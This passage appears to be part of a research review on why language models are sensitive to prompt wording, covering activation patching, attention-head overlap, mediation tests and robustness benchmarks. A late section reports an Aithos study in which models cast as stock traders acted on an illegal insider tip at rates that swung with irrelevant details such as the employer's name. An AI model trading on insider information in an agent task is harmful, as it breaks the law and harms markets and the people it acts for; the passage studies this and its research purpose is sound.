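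restoration = 1 − (difference after patching / difference before patching)

If a rewrite lowered every rating from 6 to 4 and the patch raised them to 5.5, the difference would fall from 2 to 0.5 and restoration would be 0.75.

Patching the whole hidden state after a middle or late layer restored the original ratings best. Patching only the attention or multilayer perceptron output of one layer restored them much less well. The pattern was broadly similar for rewrites that preserved the meaning and those that reversed it. Huang and colleagues infer that, once either kind of rewrite has changed the model's judgement, largely the same later processing carries the change through to the rating.

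Better restoration in later layers is partly inevitable, because copying the whole state after the last layer would reproduce the original ratings exactly. The weak effect of early patches is more informative, because it suggests that the influence of grammar is mostly in the states of earlier tokens in the early layers and reaches the last position only around the middle of the model. Huang and colleagues note that their method finds places where a patch is enough to restore the rating, which may not be where the sensitivity begins.

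The evidence for shared later processing comes mainly from the smaller models. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, rewrites that preserved meaning changed too few judgements to analyse, so Huang and colleagues patched only the negated and opposite statements.

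## Where the findings conflict and what would separate the accounts

Yang and colleagues found that instructions and examples share 73% of their lexical task heads. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson and colleagues found that the two share only 4 of their top 20 heads. The choice of model can't explain the difference, because both figures are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both groups also recorded the heads at the last token and used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

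The figures are compatible because the two groups counted different attention heads. It is harder to settle whether a weak task signal causes wrong answers, and whether familiar wording is a competing explanation or an earlier step in the same explanation.

### Why 73% and 4 of 20 can both be true

Yang and colleagues choose heads separately for each task, based on the words the heads' outputs decode to, so a head that decodes to "cities" under both styles adds to the 73% even if it has no effect on the answer. Davidson and colleagues choose heads by causal effect, averaged across tasks, so a head that strongly affects the answer can enter the top 20 even if its output decodes to nonsense.

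To check how much the two kinds of head overlap, Yang and colleagues also extracted the top 20 function-vector heads from the same model. They describe these and the lexical task heads as "largely disjoint" but don't say how many heads are in both groups. Chance alone would produce a small overlap. For example, if 100 of the model's 1,024 heads were lexical task heads for at least one task, about 2 of the 20 function-vector heads would be among them (20 × 100 / 1,024).

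One reason a head that signals a task might miss the top 20 is that the ranking averages effects across tasks. Davidson and colleagues used 50 datasets, which include 14 of Yang and colleagues' 17 tasks but also many unrelated ones, such as capitalising the last letter of a word or picking the animal from a list of objects. If a head raises the probability of the right answer by 10 percentage points for capitals and does nothing for the other 49 tasks, its average effect is 0.2 points, well below the average of 0.67 for the top 20 instruction heads. A head that only signals "city" may therefore rank below heads that help with many tasks.

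Yang and colleagues give no denominator or chance baseline for the 73%. If both styles yield the same number of heads, the styles share 73% of each set, or 84% if the 73% is a share of all the heads found under either style. Both figures are far above 4 of 20, or 20%. But if instructions yielded 10 heads and examples yielded 30, 73% of the smaller set would be about 7 heads, less than a quarter of the larger set.

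The 4 shared heads are about ten times the 0.4 expected by chance (20 × 20 / 1,024). Opiełka and colleagues give a formula for the probability of sharing at least *x* heads by chance, which they used to compare function-vector and concept-vector heads:

P(overlap ≥ *x*) = Σ C(*K*, *t*) × C(*N* − *K*, *K* − *t*) / C(*N*, *K*), summed from *t* = *x* to *K*

Here *N* is the number of heads in the model, *K* is the size of each set, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With *N* = 1,024, *K* = 20 and *x* = 4, the probability is about 1 in 2,400.

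That calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to be chosen, which understates how much overlap chance would produce. If only the heads in ten of the 32 layers had much effect, *N* would be 320 and the expected overlap would be 1.25. Four or more shared heads would then occur by chance about 3% of the time. The 7 shared heads in the two smaller Llama models are stronger evidence. Even if only 9 of their 28 layers mattered, that many would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

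Both overlaps also need an upper reference point, which researchers could get by splitting the instruction-based prompts into two random halves and selecting heads from each. If the halves shared only 80% of their lexical task heads, an overlap of 73% between styles would be close to the maximum the method could detect. Similarly, an overlap of 4 of the top 20 causal heads would seem less low if the two halves shared only 10.

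### What a count of shared heads leaves out

The logit lens decodes every output as though it came from the last layer, so it may favour later layers and increase the overlap. The causal heads that Davidson and colleagues found under both styles were also mostly in later layers. A method that mostly detects late heads could therefore find a large overlap because the two styles have converged by those layers. Comparing the lexical and causal overlaps layer by layer would show how much of the difference comes from depth.

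A shared head can also send different signals in different formats. Opiełka and colleagues found three heads in Llama-3.1-70B that were among the ten with the largest causal effects for each of their three formats. Within multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads grouped by relation, so the outputs for antonym prompts resembled one another. But for the same relation, the outputs from multiple-choice and open-ended prompts were almost at right angles. Someone who only counted shared heads would wrongly infer a common signal here. Yang and colleagues' patching experiments are therefore better evidence for a shared signal than the 73% is.

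Davidson and colleagues' ranking has a different weakness, which comes from measuring effects one head at a time and as changes in probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that most patching effects add up in the raw scores, not in the probabilities. Probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere. Suppose that a head adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the right answer:

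| Log-odds before | Probability before | Probability after | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.09 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 15.4% | 3.5 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 57.4% | 7.4 points |

The head does the same thing each time, but its measured effect varies by a factor of more than 80. This matters when comparing prompting styles because the right answer may start with very different probabilities in prompts with shuffled examples and prompts with unrelated text.

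A group of heads can raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. If ten such heads together raise the log-odds from −2 to 1, the probability rises by 61 points to 73%, whereas their separate effects add up to only 35 points. Lexical task heads could therefore rank low individually and still have a large effect when Yang and colleagues patch them together.

Researchers could remove most of these differences in one experiment by taking the 14 tasks that both groups used, ranking the heads for each task separately, and measuring their effects in log-odds after damaging both kinds of prompt in the same way. If instructions and examples still shared few causal heads, the evidence for different mechanisms would be much stronger.

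### A repair doesn't identify the fault

Yang and colleagues repaired some failed prompts by strengthening the task signal, but a strong signal might repair a prompt whatever made it fail. For example, if a prompt misspells "Bluesmobile", the model may have trouble recognising the car, even though the signal for "company" may be as strong as usual. Tripling that signal could still make "Dodge" more likely than the film's title by compensating for the problem with the subject.

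*How to use and interpret activation patching* distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying activity from a successful run into a failing one tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying activity from a failing run into a successful one tests whether the original activity was necessary. The results can differ, as they would if two sets of heads, X and Y, both carried the task signal in successful prompts and neither carried it in failing ones:

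| How the model uses X and Y | Restore X in a failing prompt | Disrupt X in a successful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Either set is enough | The answer becomes right | The answer stays right |
| The model needs both sets | The answer stays wrong | The answer becomes wrong |

Yang and colleagues' repairs are evidence of sufficiency. To test necessity, they could run the model on a successful wording and replace the head outputs with those from an unsuccessful wording of the same question. This would be better than switching the heads off, because a head may never output zero in normal use. *How to use and interpret activation patching* also recommends patching over removal in most situations.

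Disrupting the heads might have little effect even if the model normally relies on them. Opiełka and colleagues cite earlier work that found models can have backup circuits and partly compensate for a disabled component. A small drop in accuracy would therefore be hard to interpret, although a large one would be informative.

The choice of heads also needs a control. Davidson and colleagues built vectors from the heads with the smallest causal effects, and these did not improve accuracy over using no vector. Vectors from the heads with the most negative effects often lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues instead kept the same heads and patched in averages from a related task. They do not report patching random heads.

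Such a control should use the same number of heads as the lexical task heads, from the same layers, and scale their outputs to the same norm, since a larger vector can have a larger effect simply because of its size. Cho and colleagues showed that this kind of control is practical by comparing denoising heads with an equal number of random ones, though they switched the heads off and did not test lexical task heads.

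### How much of the gap passes through the heads

Mediation analysis measures how much of one thing's effect on another passes through something in between. Here, the wording of a prompt affects accuracy, and the task signal may be in between. Suppose that wording A scores 80% and wording B scores 40% on the same questions. Researchers then rerun wording B but give the lexical task heads the outputs they had under wording A. If accuracy rises to 60%,

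share through the heads = (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5

Half of the gap passes through those heads, and the other half must come from elsewhere in the model.

The reverse experiment runs wording A with the head outputs from wording B. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, this direction gives a share of 10 / 40, or 25%. The two estimates would differ if, for example, other parts of the model partly made up for a weak task signal under wording A. Reporting both would give a fairer picture than choosing one.

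These numbers can't come from the repair experiment, because it includes only prompts that failed, and on those the patch can only improve accuracy. In a full test of wording B on 100 questions, the patch might correct 15 of the 60 wrong answers but spoil 5 of the 40 right ones. Accuracy would rise to 50%, and the share through the heads would be a quarter. An experiment on the failed prompts alone would count the 15 corrections and miss the 5 new errors.

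The strength of the patch also matters. To measure what normally causes the gap, researchers must give wording B the signal that wording A actually produces, with a scaling factor of 1. Suppose the signal's strength is 4 under wording B and 6 under wording A, and a patch with a strength of 18 raises accuracy under wording B to 80%. That result shows what an unusually strong signal can do, but to explain the gap, researchers need to measure how far accuracy rises when the strength goes from 4 to 6.

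Copying the outputs question by question could transfer the answer along with the task signal. Averaging over many questions reduces this risk, but replacing individual outputs with an average can also affect accuracy. A suitable control is to patch wording B's own average into wording B. If that raised accuracy from 40% to 45%, and the average from wording A raised it to 60%, only 15 of the 20 points gained would come from the difference between the two wordings.

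Averages from successful prompts may also contain an instruction to reply with only the answer word. This would survive averaging because every successful prompt shares it. A patch could then repair a prompt that failed only because the model began its reply with "The". Yang and colleagues' control with currency prompts addresses this for bare prompts, but they don't describe the same control for failed instructions, which already name the task. If averages from the currency task made the model answer "Tokyo" after a failed question about Japan's capital, the format of the reply would be the more likely problem.

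The measure of success can change the result as well. Suppose that the right answer has a probability of 1% under wording B, 99% under wording A, and 9% after patching:

| Measure | Wording B | After patching | Wording A | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4.6 | −2.3 | 4.6 | 25% |
| Probability | 1% | 9% | 99% | 8% |
| Right or wrong, if another answer ranks first after patching | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

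Accuracy matters most to users, but it can hide a real contribution from the attention heads. For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends using several measures, including at least one that changes smoothly and roughly in line with the raw scores.

### Do the two kinds of head work together?

The same approach could show how lexical task heads relate to function-vector heads. Lexical task heads may identify the task and function-vector heads then carry it out, or each set may affect the answer independently.

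Opiełka and colleagues leave a similar question open for concept-vector heads. Both these and lexical task heads track the task across different prompts, but they may not be the same heads. Concept vectors had very little effect on prompts without examples, whereas patching lexical task heads recovered up to 90% of performance on bare prompts. Differences in method may explain some of this gap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting for steering used a single head with its output multiplied by 10, while Yang and colleagues patched a whole group of heads.

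Researchers could separate the possibilities by patching the lexical task heads while holding the function-vector heads at the outputs they had under wording B. Suppose the patch normally raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, but only to 45% with the function-vector heads held fixed. Then 15 of the 20 points depend on changes in the function-vector heads. If accuracy still rose to 60%, the lexical task heads would be raising it by another route. The test can detect influence only on function-vector heads in layers after the lexical task heads, because information doesn't flow backwards through the layers.

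If most of the effect passed through function-vector heads, the two main accounts would fit together. Instructions and examples could produce the same description of the task, with partly different heads acting on it in each case. The accounts would conflict more if each style's function-vector heads still worked normally after researchers disrupted the lexical task heads. The shared signal would then be real, but the model would depend little on it.

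### Patches that open unused pathways

Even a patch that works may do so through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this for subspace patching, which replaces only the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions. A small network with three internal units is enough to show the problem. For an input *x*, let

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, and output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

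The first unit, *h*₁, varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second, *h*₂, is connected to the output but is always zero, so only *h*₃ normally determines the result. Suppose a run with *x* = 0 is patched from a run with *x* = 1, but only along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The units change from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output changes from 0 to 1, as it would if *h*₃ were patched instead. A researcher could easily conclude that the network stores the relevant information along the patched direction, although the patch works only by switching on a unit that is otherwise always zero.

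Something similar happens in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which a model must choose the right name to complete a sentence. Patching one direction in a multilayer perceptron reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the perceptron's entire output increased it by 8%. The paper also notes a reply by Wu and colleagues that such effects can still be meaningful.

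Yang and colleagues replaced the whole outputs of heads, so the illusion doesn't apply directly to their work. Large scaling factors still pose a related risk, and mixing strong signals from some heads with unchanged activity in the rest could also create a combination that never occurs in ordinary use. They could check the size of the outputs by comparing the norms of patched outputs with the range across unpatched prompts. If successful prompts had norms between 4 and 8 but repairs began only at 15, the repairs would be weak evidence of how the model usually succeeds.

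The concern is greater for interventions that researchers train to produce an effect, such as the filter Cho and colleagues optimised for correct answers. Training could select an unused pathway simply because using it improves the score. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* suggests removing the part of the patched direction that has no causal connection to the output. If the remaining part has a similar effect on its own, the illusion is less likely.

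Damaged prompts can also make a model behave abnormally. In experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that results could change with both the measure and the way researchers corrupted the input. It also reports tentative evidence that some corruptions have this effect on models' behavior. Averaging over several kinds of uninformative text, as Davidson and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

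### Familiar wording as the earlier cause

The familiarity account and the task-signal account describe different stages of the process. How familiar a prompt is depends on the model's training, while head activity is part of how the model responds to it. Unfamiliar wording could weaken the task signal, and the weak signal could then cause the wrong answer. For example, the model may have seen few requests for an "antithesis", so that word might activate L13 H22, the head that decodes to "opposite", less strongly than "antonym" does.

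Yang and colleagues report no measure of perplexity, so their results can't show whether this happens. A first step would be to measure the perplexity of many wordings, the activity of the lexical task heads, and the log-probability of the right answer, and then fit two equations:

activity = constant + *a* × log(perplexity)

log P(answer) = constant + *b* × activity + *c* × log(perplexity)

Here *a* × *b* is the part of the relation between perplexity and the answer that runs through head activity, and *c* is the rest. If *a* = −0.5, *b* = 1.2 and *c* = −0.2, then *a* × *b* is −0.6 and the total is −0.8, so three quarters of the relation would pass through the task signal. If *a* × *b* were close to zero and *c* close to −0.8, familiarity would be affecting the answer by some other route.

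Such a regression would need more wordings per task than Yang and colleagues used. They list 101 instruction templates, but only five or six for each task. Gonen and colleagues had at least 94 prompts per task, which is closer to enough. The equations should also account for differences between questions, since an obscure subject could both raise perplexity and make the answer harder to retrieve.

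A regression can't establish cause, because clear wording might separately lower perplexity and strengthen the signal. Comparing wordings matched for length and probability would be a stricter test. Davidson and colleagues used this kind of matching to find a neutral text for each instruction. They cut sampled Wikipedia passages off at different lengths and stored about 65,000 of the openings with their probabilities. For each instruction, they took about 100 openings of roughly the same length and kept those closest to it in probability. Researchers could adapt this procedure to match a few hundred paraphrases of one instruction.

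They could then compare pairs that match in either perplexity or head activity:

| Comparison | Familiarity acts by another route | Signal strength matters, but not familiarity | Familiarity acts through the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same perplexity, different head activity | Similar accuracy | Different accuracy | Different accuracy |
| Different perplexity, same head activity | Different accuracy | Similar accuracy | Similar accuracy |
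| Perplexity and head activity across all wordings | No relation needed | No relation | Higher perplexity goes with lower activity |

Researchers should choose the pairs using one set of questions and measure accuracy on another. Otherwise, a subject that happens to produce both a strong signal and a correct answer could make signal strength and accuracy seem more closely related than they are.

Patching could then test the direction of causation. For example, when a familiar wording scores 80% and a rare one 40%, patching the familiar wording's head activity into the rare one at normal strength should close much of the gap if familiarity acts through the signal. The same experiment would help test Liu and Chu's view that distance between hidden states drives sensitivity. If the patch closed most of the accuracy gap but left the two hidden states almost as far apart as before, most of that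 distance would have little to do with the wrong answers.

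## Evidence from paraphrases, longer tasks and current models

Most of the experiments that look inside models compare an instruction with a list of examples, while users more often notice that one phrasing of a request works and another doesn't. The experiments also mostly call for short answers, like "Tokyo" or "Dodge", and use models that anyone can download, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. They mostly leave open whether the explanations hold for ordinary rewording, longer tasks and the models most people use.

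### Five wordings of one instruction

Yang and colleagues tested some rewording. They patched averages from five instruction templates, as well as from examples, into bare prompts. The templates they list for capitals range from "What capital city does this country have?" to "Country -> Capital". The averages from different templates raised accuracy by similar amounts, so later layers can use the signal from any of these wordings.

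This is good evidence that the wordings share a signal, but it doesn't explain why some work better than others. If a template fails because its signal is weak, its averages should need more scaling to have the same effect. Suppose the signal's strength is 3 under one template and 6 under another, and the model needs a strength of 12 to name the capital. The first template's averages then need to be scaled by 4 and the second's by 2. If both needed the same factor, weak signals would be an unlikely cause of the difference in accuracy.

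However, the averages seem to come only from prompts the model answered correctly. A template that works for only a fifth of the words may still produce a strong signal for that fifth. Averaging over all the prompts for each template, including those the model got wrong, would be a fairer test.

The 73% overlap between instructions and examples is also weak evidence about the effect of rewording. A head counts as responding to instructions if its output names the task on at least 10% of the instruction prompts. Each of the six equally common templates supplies about 17% of those prompts, so a head that responded to only one wording would still qualify. Calculating the overlap between pairs of templates would fix this.

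### Tasks with two steps

Yang and colleagues tested three tasks that require two steps. In two of them, the model had to get from a park or landmark to its country and then to the capital, for example from Band-e Amir National Park to Afghanistan to Kabul. In the third, it had to get from a product to a company and then to its chief executive. The researchers identified the lexical task heads for each step separately, such as "country" heads and "capital city" heads. Activating these heads by patching recovered 12% to 50% of performance, depending on the task.

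The best result is well below the 90% reached on the easiest one-step task. That isn't surprising, because naming both steps doesn't fully specify the task. "Country" and "capital" would also fit a request to name the country that a capital belongs to, so the model must also represent the order of the steps.

Some of the recovered answers may not have involved two steps. A model could associate the Eiffel Tower directly with Paris, without first working out that it is in France. Patching only the "capital city" heads would show how often that happens.

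### Changing the language of a program

The longest outputs in the study are computer programs. Yang and colleagues used 164 problems from HumanEval-X, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, and looked for heads that decode to "Python" or "JavaScript". They then amplified the Python heads while the model completed a JavaScript function. The model continued in JavaScript when the scaling factor was small, switched to Python 90% of the time when it was moderate, and repeated "Python" when it was very large.

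The 90% figure may overstate how well this works. In the printed example of a successful switch, the Python code is inside JavaScript comments, which a computer ignores when it runs the program. The example in the opposite direction likewise has JavaScript inside Python comments. Yang and colleagues report how often the language changed, but not whether the new code solved the problem.

Still, the experiment shows that lexical task heads can influence many lines of text, not just the next word. It doesn't test prompt sensitivity, because it doesn't compare alternative wordings. A programming language is also an unusually easy task property to find with the logit lens, since it has a one-word name. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to more abstract tasks. For example, no single word describes a request to make an email friendlier without changing the dates.

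### Size and instruction tuning

Romanou and colleagues compared open models of several sizes with two closed models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both of which have newer successors. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, on average across six multiple-choice benchmarks, under the worst variant of each kind:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
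|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Larger models were usually more stable, but the benefit was uneven. Across the four kinds of change, the average loss fell from 11.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B to 5.7 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Most of that improvement came from smaller losses with stray characters and added context, while typos remained nearly as harmful. In the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse with stray characters than the 4-billion-parameter model.

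The two closed models differed most on paraphrases, where Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points and GPT-5 lost 5.7. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computation, so its result doesn't show how it would perform with more reasoning. Claude's loss may also be small because answers that changed from wrong to right offset others that changed from right to wrong.

Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in some models' results to the prompt, but this share is a poor way to compare strong models with weak ones. Suppose both models have 10 unstable questions in a test of 100 and get each of these right under half the prompts. The strong model always gets the other 90 right, and the weak one always gets 45 right and 45 wrong:

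| Model | Accuracy | Total variance | Variance within questions | Share due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.025 | 53% |
| Weak | 50% | 0.25 | 0.025 | 10% |

The two models are equally unstable, but the strong one looks five times as brittle because its results vary little for other reasons. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so their analysis counts any randomness in the replies as an effect of the prompt.

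Older results on model size were also mixed. In 2024, Zhuo and colleagues found Llama3-70B the most robust of eight open models, but Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive. Larger Qwen1.5 models became more robust than smaller ones only as the prompts included more worked examples. The comparison of 50 open models by Qin and colleagues, which found that scale reduces sensitivity, remains the strongest evidence of a general trend.

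Very small models can be extremely sensitive to prompt wording. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B scored 91% on one task with the original prompt and 55% with a neutral rewording. The paper uses four phrasings per task and concludes that a high score from a single prompt isn't a sound basis for deploying such a model.

Instruction tuning doesn't reliably make models less sensitive to prompts either. It did on average in Qin and colleagues' comparison, but the tuned Llama-3.1-8B was far less consistent than its base version in one of Kang and colleagues' formatting tests.

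### Models that reason before answering

Some newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This could reduce prompt sensitivity, because the model can restate the question in its own words and work from that. It could also increase sensitivity, because a small initial difference has more chances to grow in a longer reply.

Evidence from inside these models is limited. Yang and colleagues found lexical task heads in both the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They plot patching results for both versions but give no numbers in the text, and their results on overlap between instructions and examples don't include Qwen3. They measured the heads at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning begins. In normal use, a thinking model may produce hundreds of tokens between that point and its answer, and nobody has shown that the same signal still guides the answer.

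Two small behavioural checks found little sensitivity to wording. *ReasonIF* (2025), which measures whether models follow instructions about how to reason, compared two wordings of those instructions on three large reasoning models and found no significant difference. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five paraphrased system prompts on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason about mathematics, and the model's accuracy changed only modestly.

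Neither check shows that reasoning made the models stable. Showing that would require testing the same paraphrases with reasoning switched on and off, or before and after reasoning training. *ReasonIF* concludes that large reasoning models are largely insensitive to wording, but two prompts are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

Romanou and colleagues, however, report that variation between prompts persisted across reasoning settings. In Kang and colleagues' formatting tests, asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering made it less consistent on common-sense questions. Reasoning may help some models on some tasks, but there is no good evidence that it removes prompt sensitivity in general.

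### A stable answer in a broken format

Many programs can't use a model's answer, even a correct one, unless it is in an exact format. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, assessed the answer and the format separately. They asked eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The reply had to be in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and contain the category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases. They ran a base prompt and three paraphrases of it three times each.

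Here are the results for four of the models. The first four columns of figures show how often a reply contained usable JSON:

| Model | Base | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Same category as under the base prompt | Same category in all three base runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 96% | 98% | 97% | 91–93% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 98% | 31% | 94–95% | 98% |
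| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 15% | 28% | 96% | 83–94% | 88% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38% | 29% | 89% | 14% | 20–35% | 34% |

Two paraphrases broke the format in more than two thirds of Qwen2.5-7B's replies but hardly changed the category it chose. A benchmark that accepted only valid JSON would therefore show a large drop in accuracy. The repeated runs show that chance can't explain the format failures. Olmo-3-7B, by contrast, often gave inconsistent results even when the prompt stayed the same.

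However, the paraphrases are not quite equivalent. The base prompt and the second paraphrase require the key phrases to be in a list, but the first and third paraphrases leave out the word "list". Qwen2.5-7B failed on those two, and in the paper's example of a failure, the model wrote the phrases one after another without the brackets that make a list. The missing word may therefore have caused much of the problem, but it can't explain the results for Llama-3-8B, which failed on the second paraphrase and did well on the third.

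The experiment also points to a gap in explanations based on the model's internal representations. With a prompt like this, the model has to choose a category, copy phrases and build a valid object, and it can choose the right category but fail to build a valid object. A single task signal that is either strong or weak would not explain that pattern. The model would need separate signals for different requirements, and researchers have not looked for them in prompts of this kind.

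### Agents and repeated decisions

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending a message. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an agent's early misreading of an instruction can affect everything it does afterwards. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time under one wording and 95% under another. If the steps are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right 82% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. An agent that notices its mistakes could do better.

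Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, included rewording among twelve measures of how reliable agents are. Their score is

prompt robustness = min(accuracy with paraphrases / accuracy with original prompts, 1)

An agent that completes 80% of tasks with the original prompts and 72% with paraphrases scores 0.9. Like accuracy spread, the score doesn't show changes on individual tasks that cancel out. Because the score is capped at 1, luck can lower it but can't raise it above that.

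Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. Their measure of overall reliability includes many things besides prompt sensitivity. They say research is most needed on consistency between repeated runs and the ability to predict failure.

Repeating a prompt can't show whether its wording affects the answer. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose the 20 most important genes from a set of borderline cases in response to two prompts with similar meanings. Each prompt gave highly stable lists when repeated, but for some models, the two prompts' lists had very few genes in common. Borderline genes are probably nearly tied, so even a small effect of wording could reorder many of them.

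*Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, a blog post from Aithos, a foundation that studies AI decision-making, reports the most dramatic result for agents. Aithos put seven models in the role of a stock trader who receives an illegal tip and whose company faces bankruptcy. It wrote 36 versions of the scenario, ran each 300 times, and counted how often the model traded on the tip. For Llama-3.3-70B, that rate differed by up to 88.7 percentage points between versions.

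Chance can't account for that spread, because 36 versions with the same true rate of 50%, run 300 times each, would typically span only about 12 points.

Not all of the versions preserve the meaning, though. In the published example, a rewrite changes a "surprise merger announcement" to a major acquisition that the company will announce tomorrow, and the stock's loss from 7% to 8%. A definite date could make the tip more tempting. Aithos has withheld the full set of rewrites to keep them out of training data, so readers can't easily check the others.

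The test of company names is cleaner. Llama-3.3-70B made the illegal trade in these shares of runs, depending on the name of its employer:

| Company name | Illegal trades |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77% |
| Granite Capital | 53% |
| Meridian Partners | 43% |

A company's name has no bearing on whether insider trading is legal, so this is strong evidence of sensitivity to an irrelevant detail, though it comes from only one scenario. DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Qwen3-235B also varied widely across the 36 versions. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4 Sonnet refused every time. Their consistency may come from a very strong tendency to refuse in this scenario, which rewording could weaken without changing the decision. They might be less consistent when the right choice is less obvious.

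The four models that sometimes broke the law did so more often with the original published scenario than they did, on average, with the rewrites. Aithos suggests that the original may contain subtle cues that the rewrites removed, or that the models learned the behaviour from the paper that introduced the scenario. In the second case, familiar wording would be bringing back the behaviour that went with it.

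Familiarity may also affect scores on ordinary benchmarks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that few models kept their accuracy when the questions were paraphrased and that very few improved. More models seemed to do better with the original wording on older benchmarks, as one would expect if they had memorised the questions, but the correlation was not significant.

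### Accounts that nobody has tested on closed models

Researchers have not directly tested three of the explanations on a large closed model: that all wordings feed a shared task signal, that different prompts use different heads, and that wording persists in the hidden states and pushes those of differently worded prompts apart. To test the first two, researchers need to read and change the outputs of individual heads while the model runs. The analysis in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* also requires the gradient, which researchers calculate from the model's weights. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few output tokens.

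The familiarity account can be partly tested without access to a model's internals or training data. Lu and colleagues measured word frequency with public sources and tested GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model. Perplexity is harder to measure because it requires the model's probability for every token of the prompt, and measuring exposure directly requires the training data. The effect of scoring is the easiest to study because better scoring needs only the model's replies. Hua and colleagues did this with three closed models, though all were smaller, cheaper versions.

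Developers of closed models could run the internal tests themselves, and outside researchers could learn more by studying large open models that show strong effects. Llama-3.3-70B is about the same size as the largest model Yang and colleagues studied, so their methods should be practical for the trading scenario. Researchers could copy head activity from the "Meridian Partners" version into the "Phoenix Asset Management" version at normal strength and count the illegal trades. If the rate fell from 88% towards 43%, they could look for the heads that caused the drop and check whether those heads represent the rule against insider trading or something else about the company.
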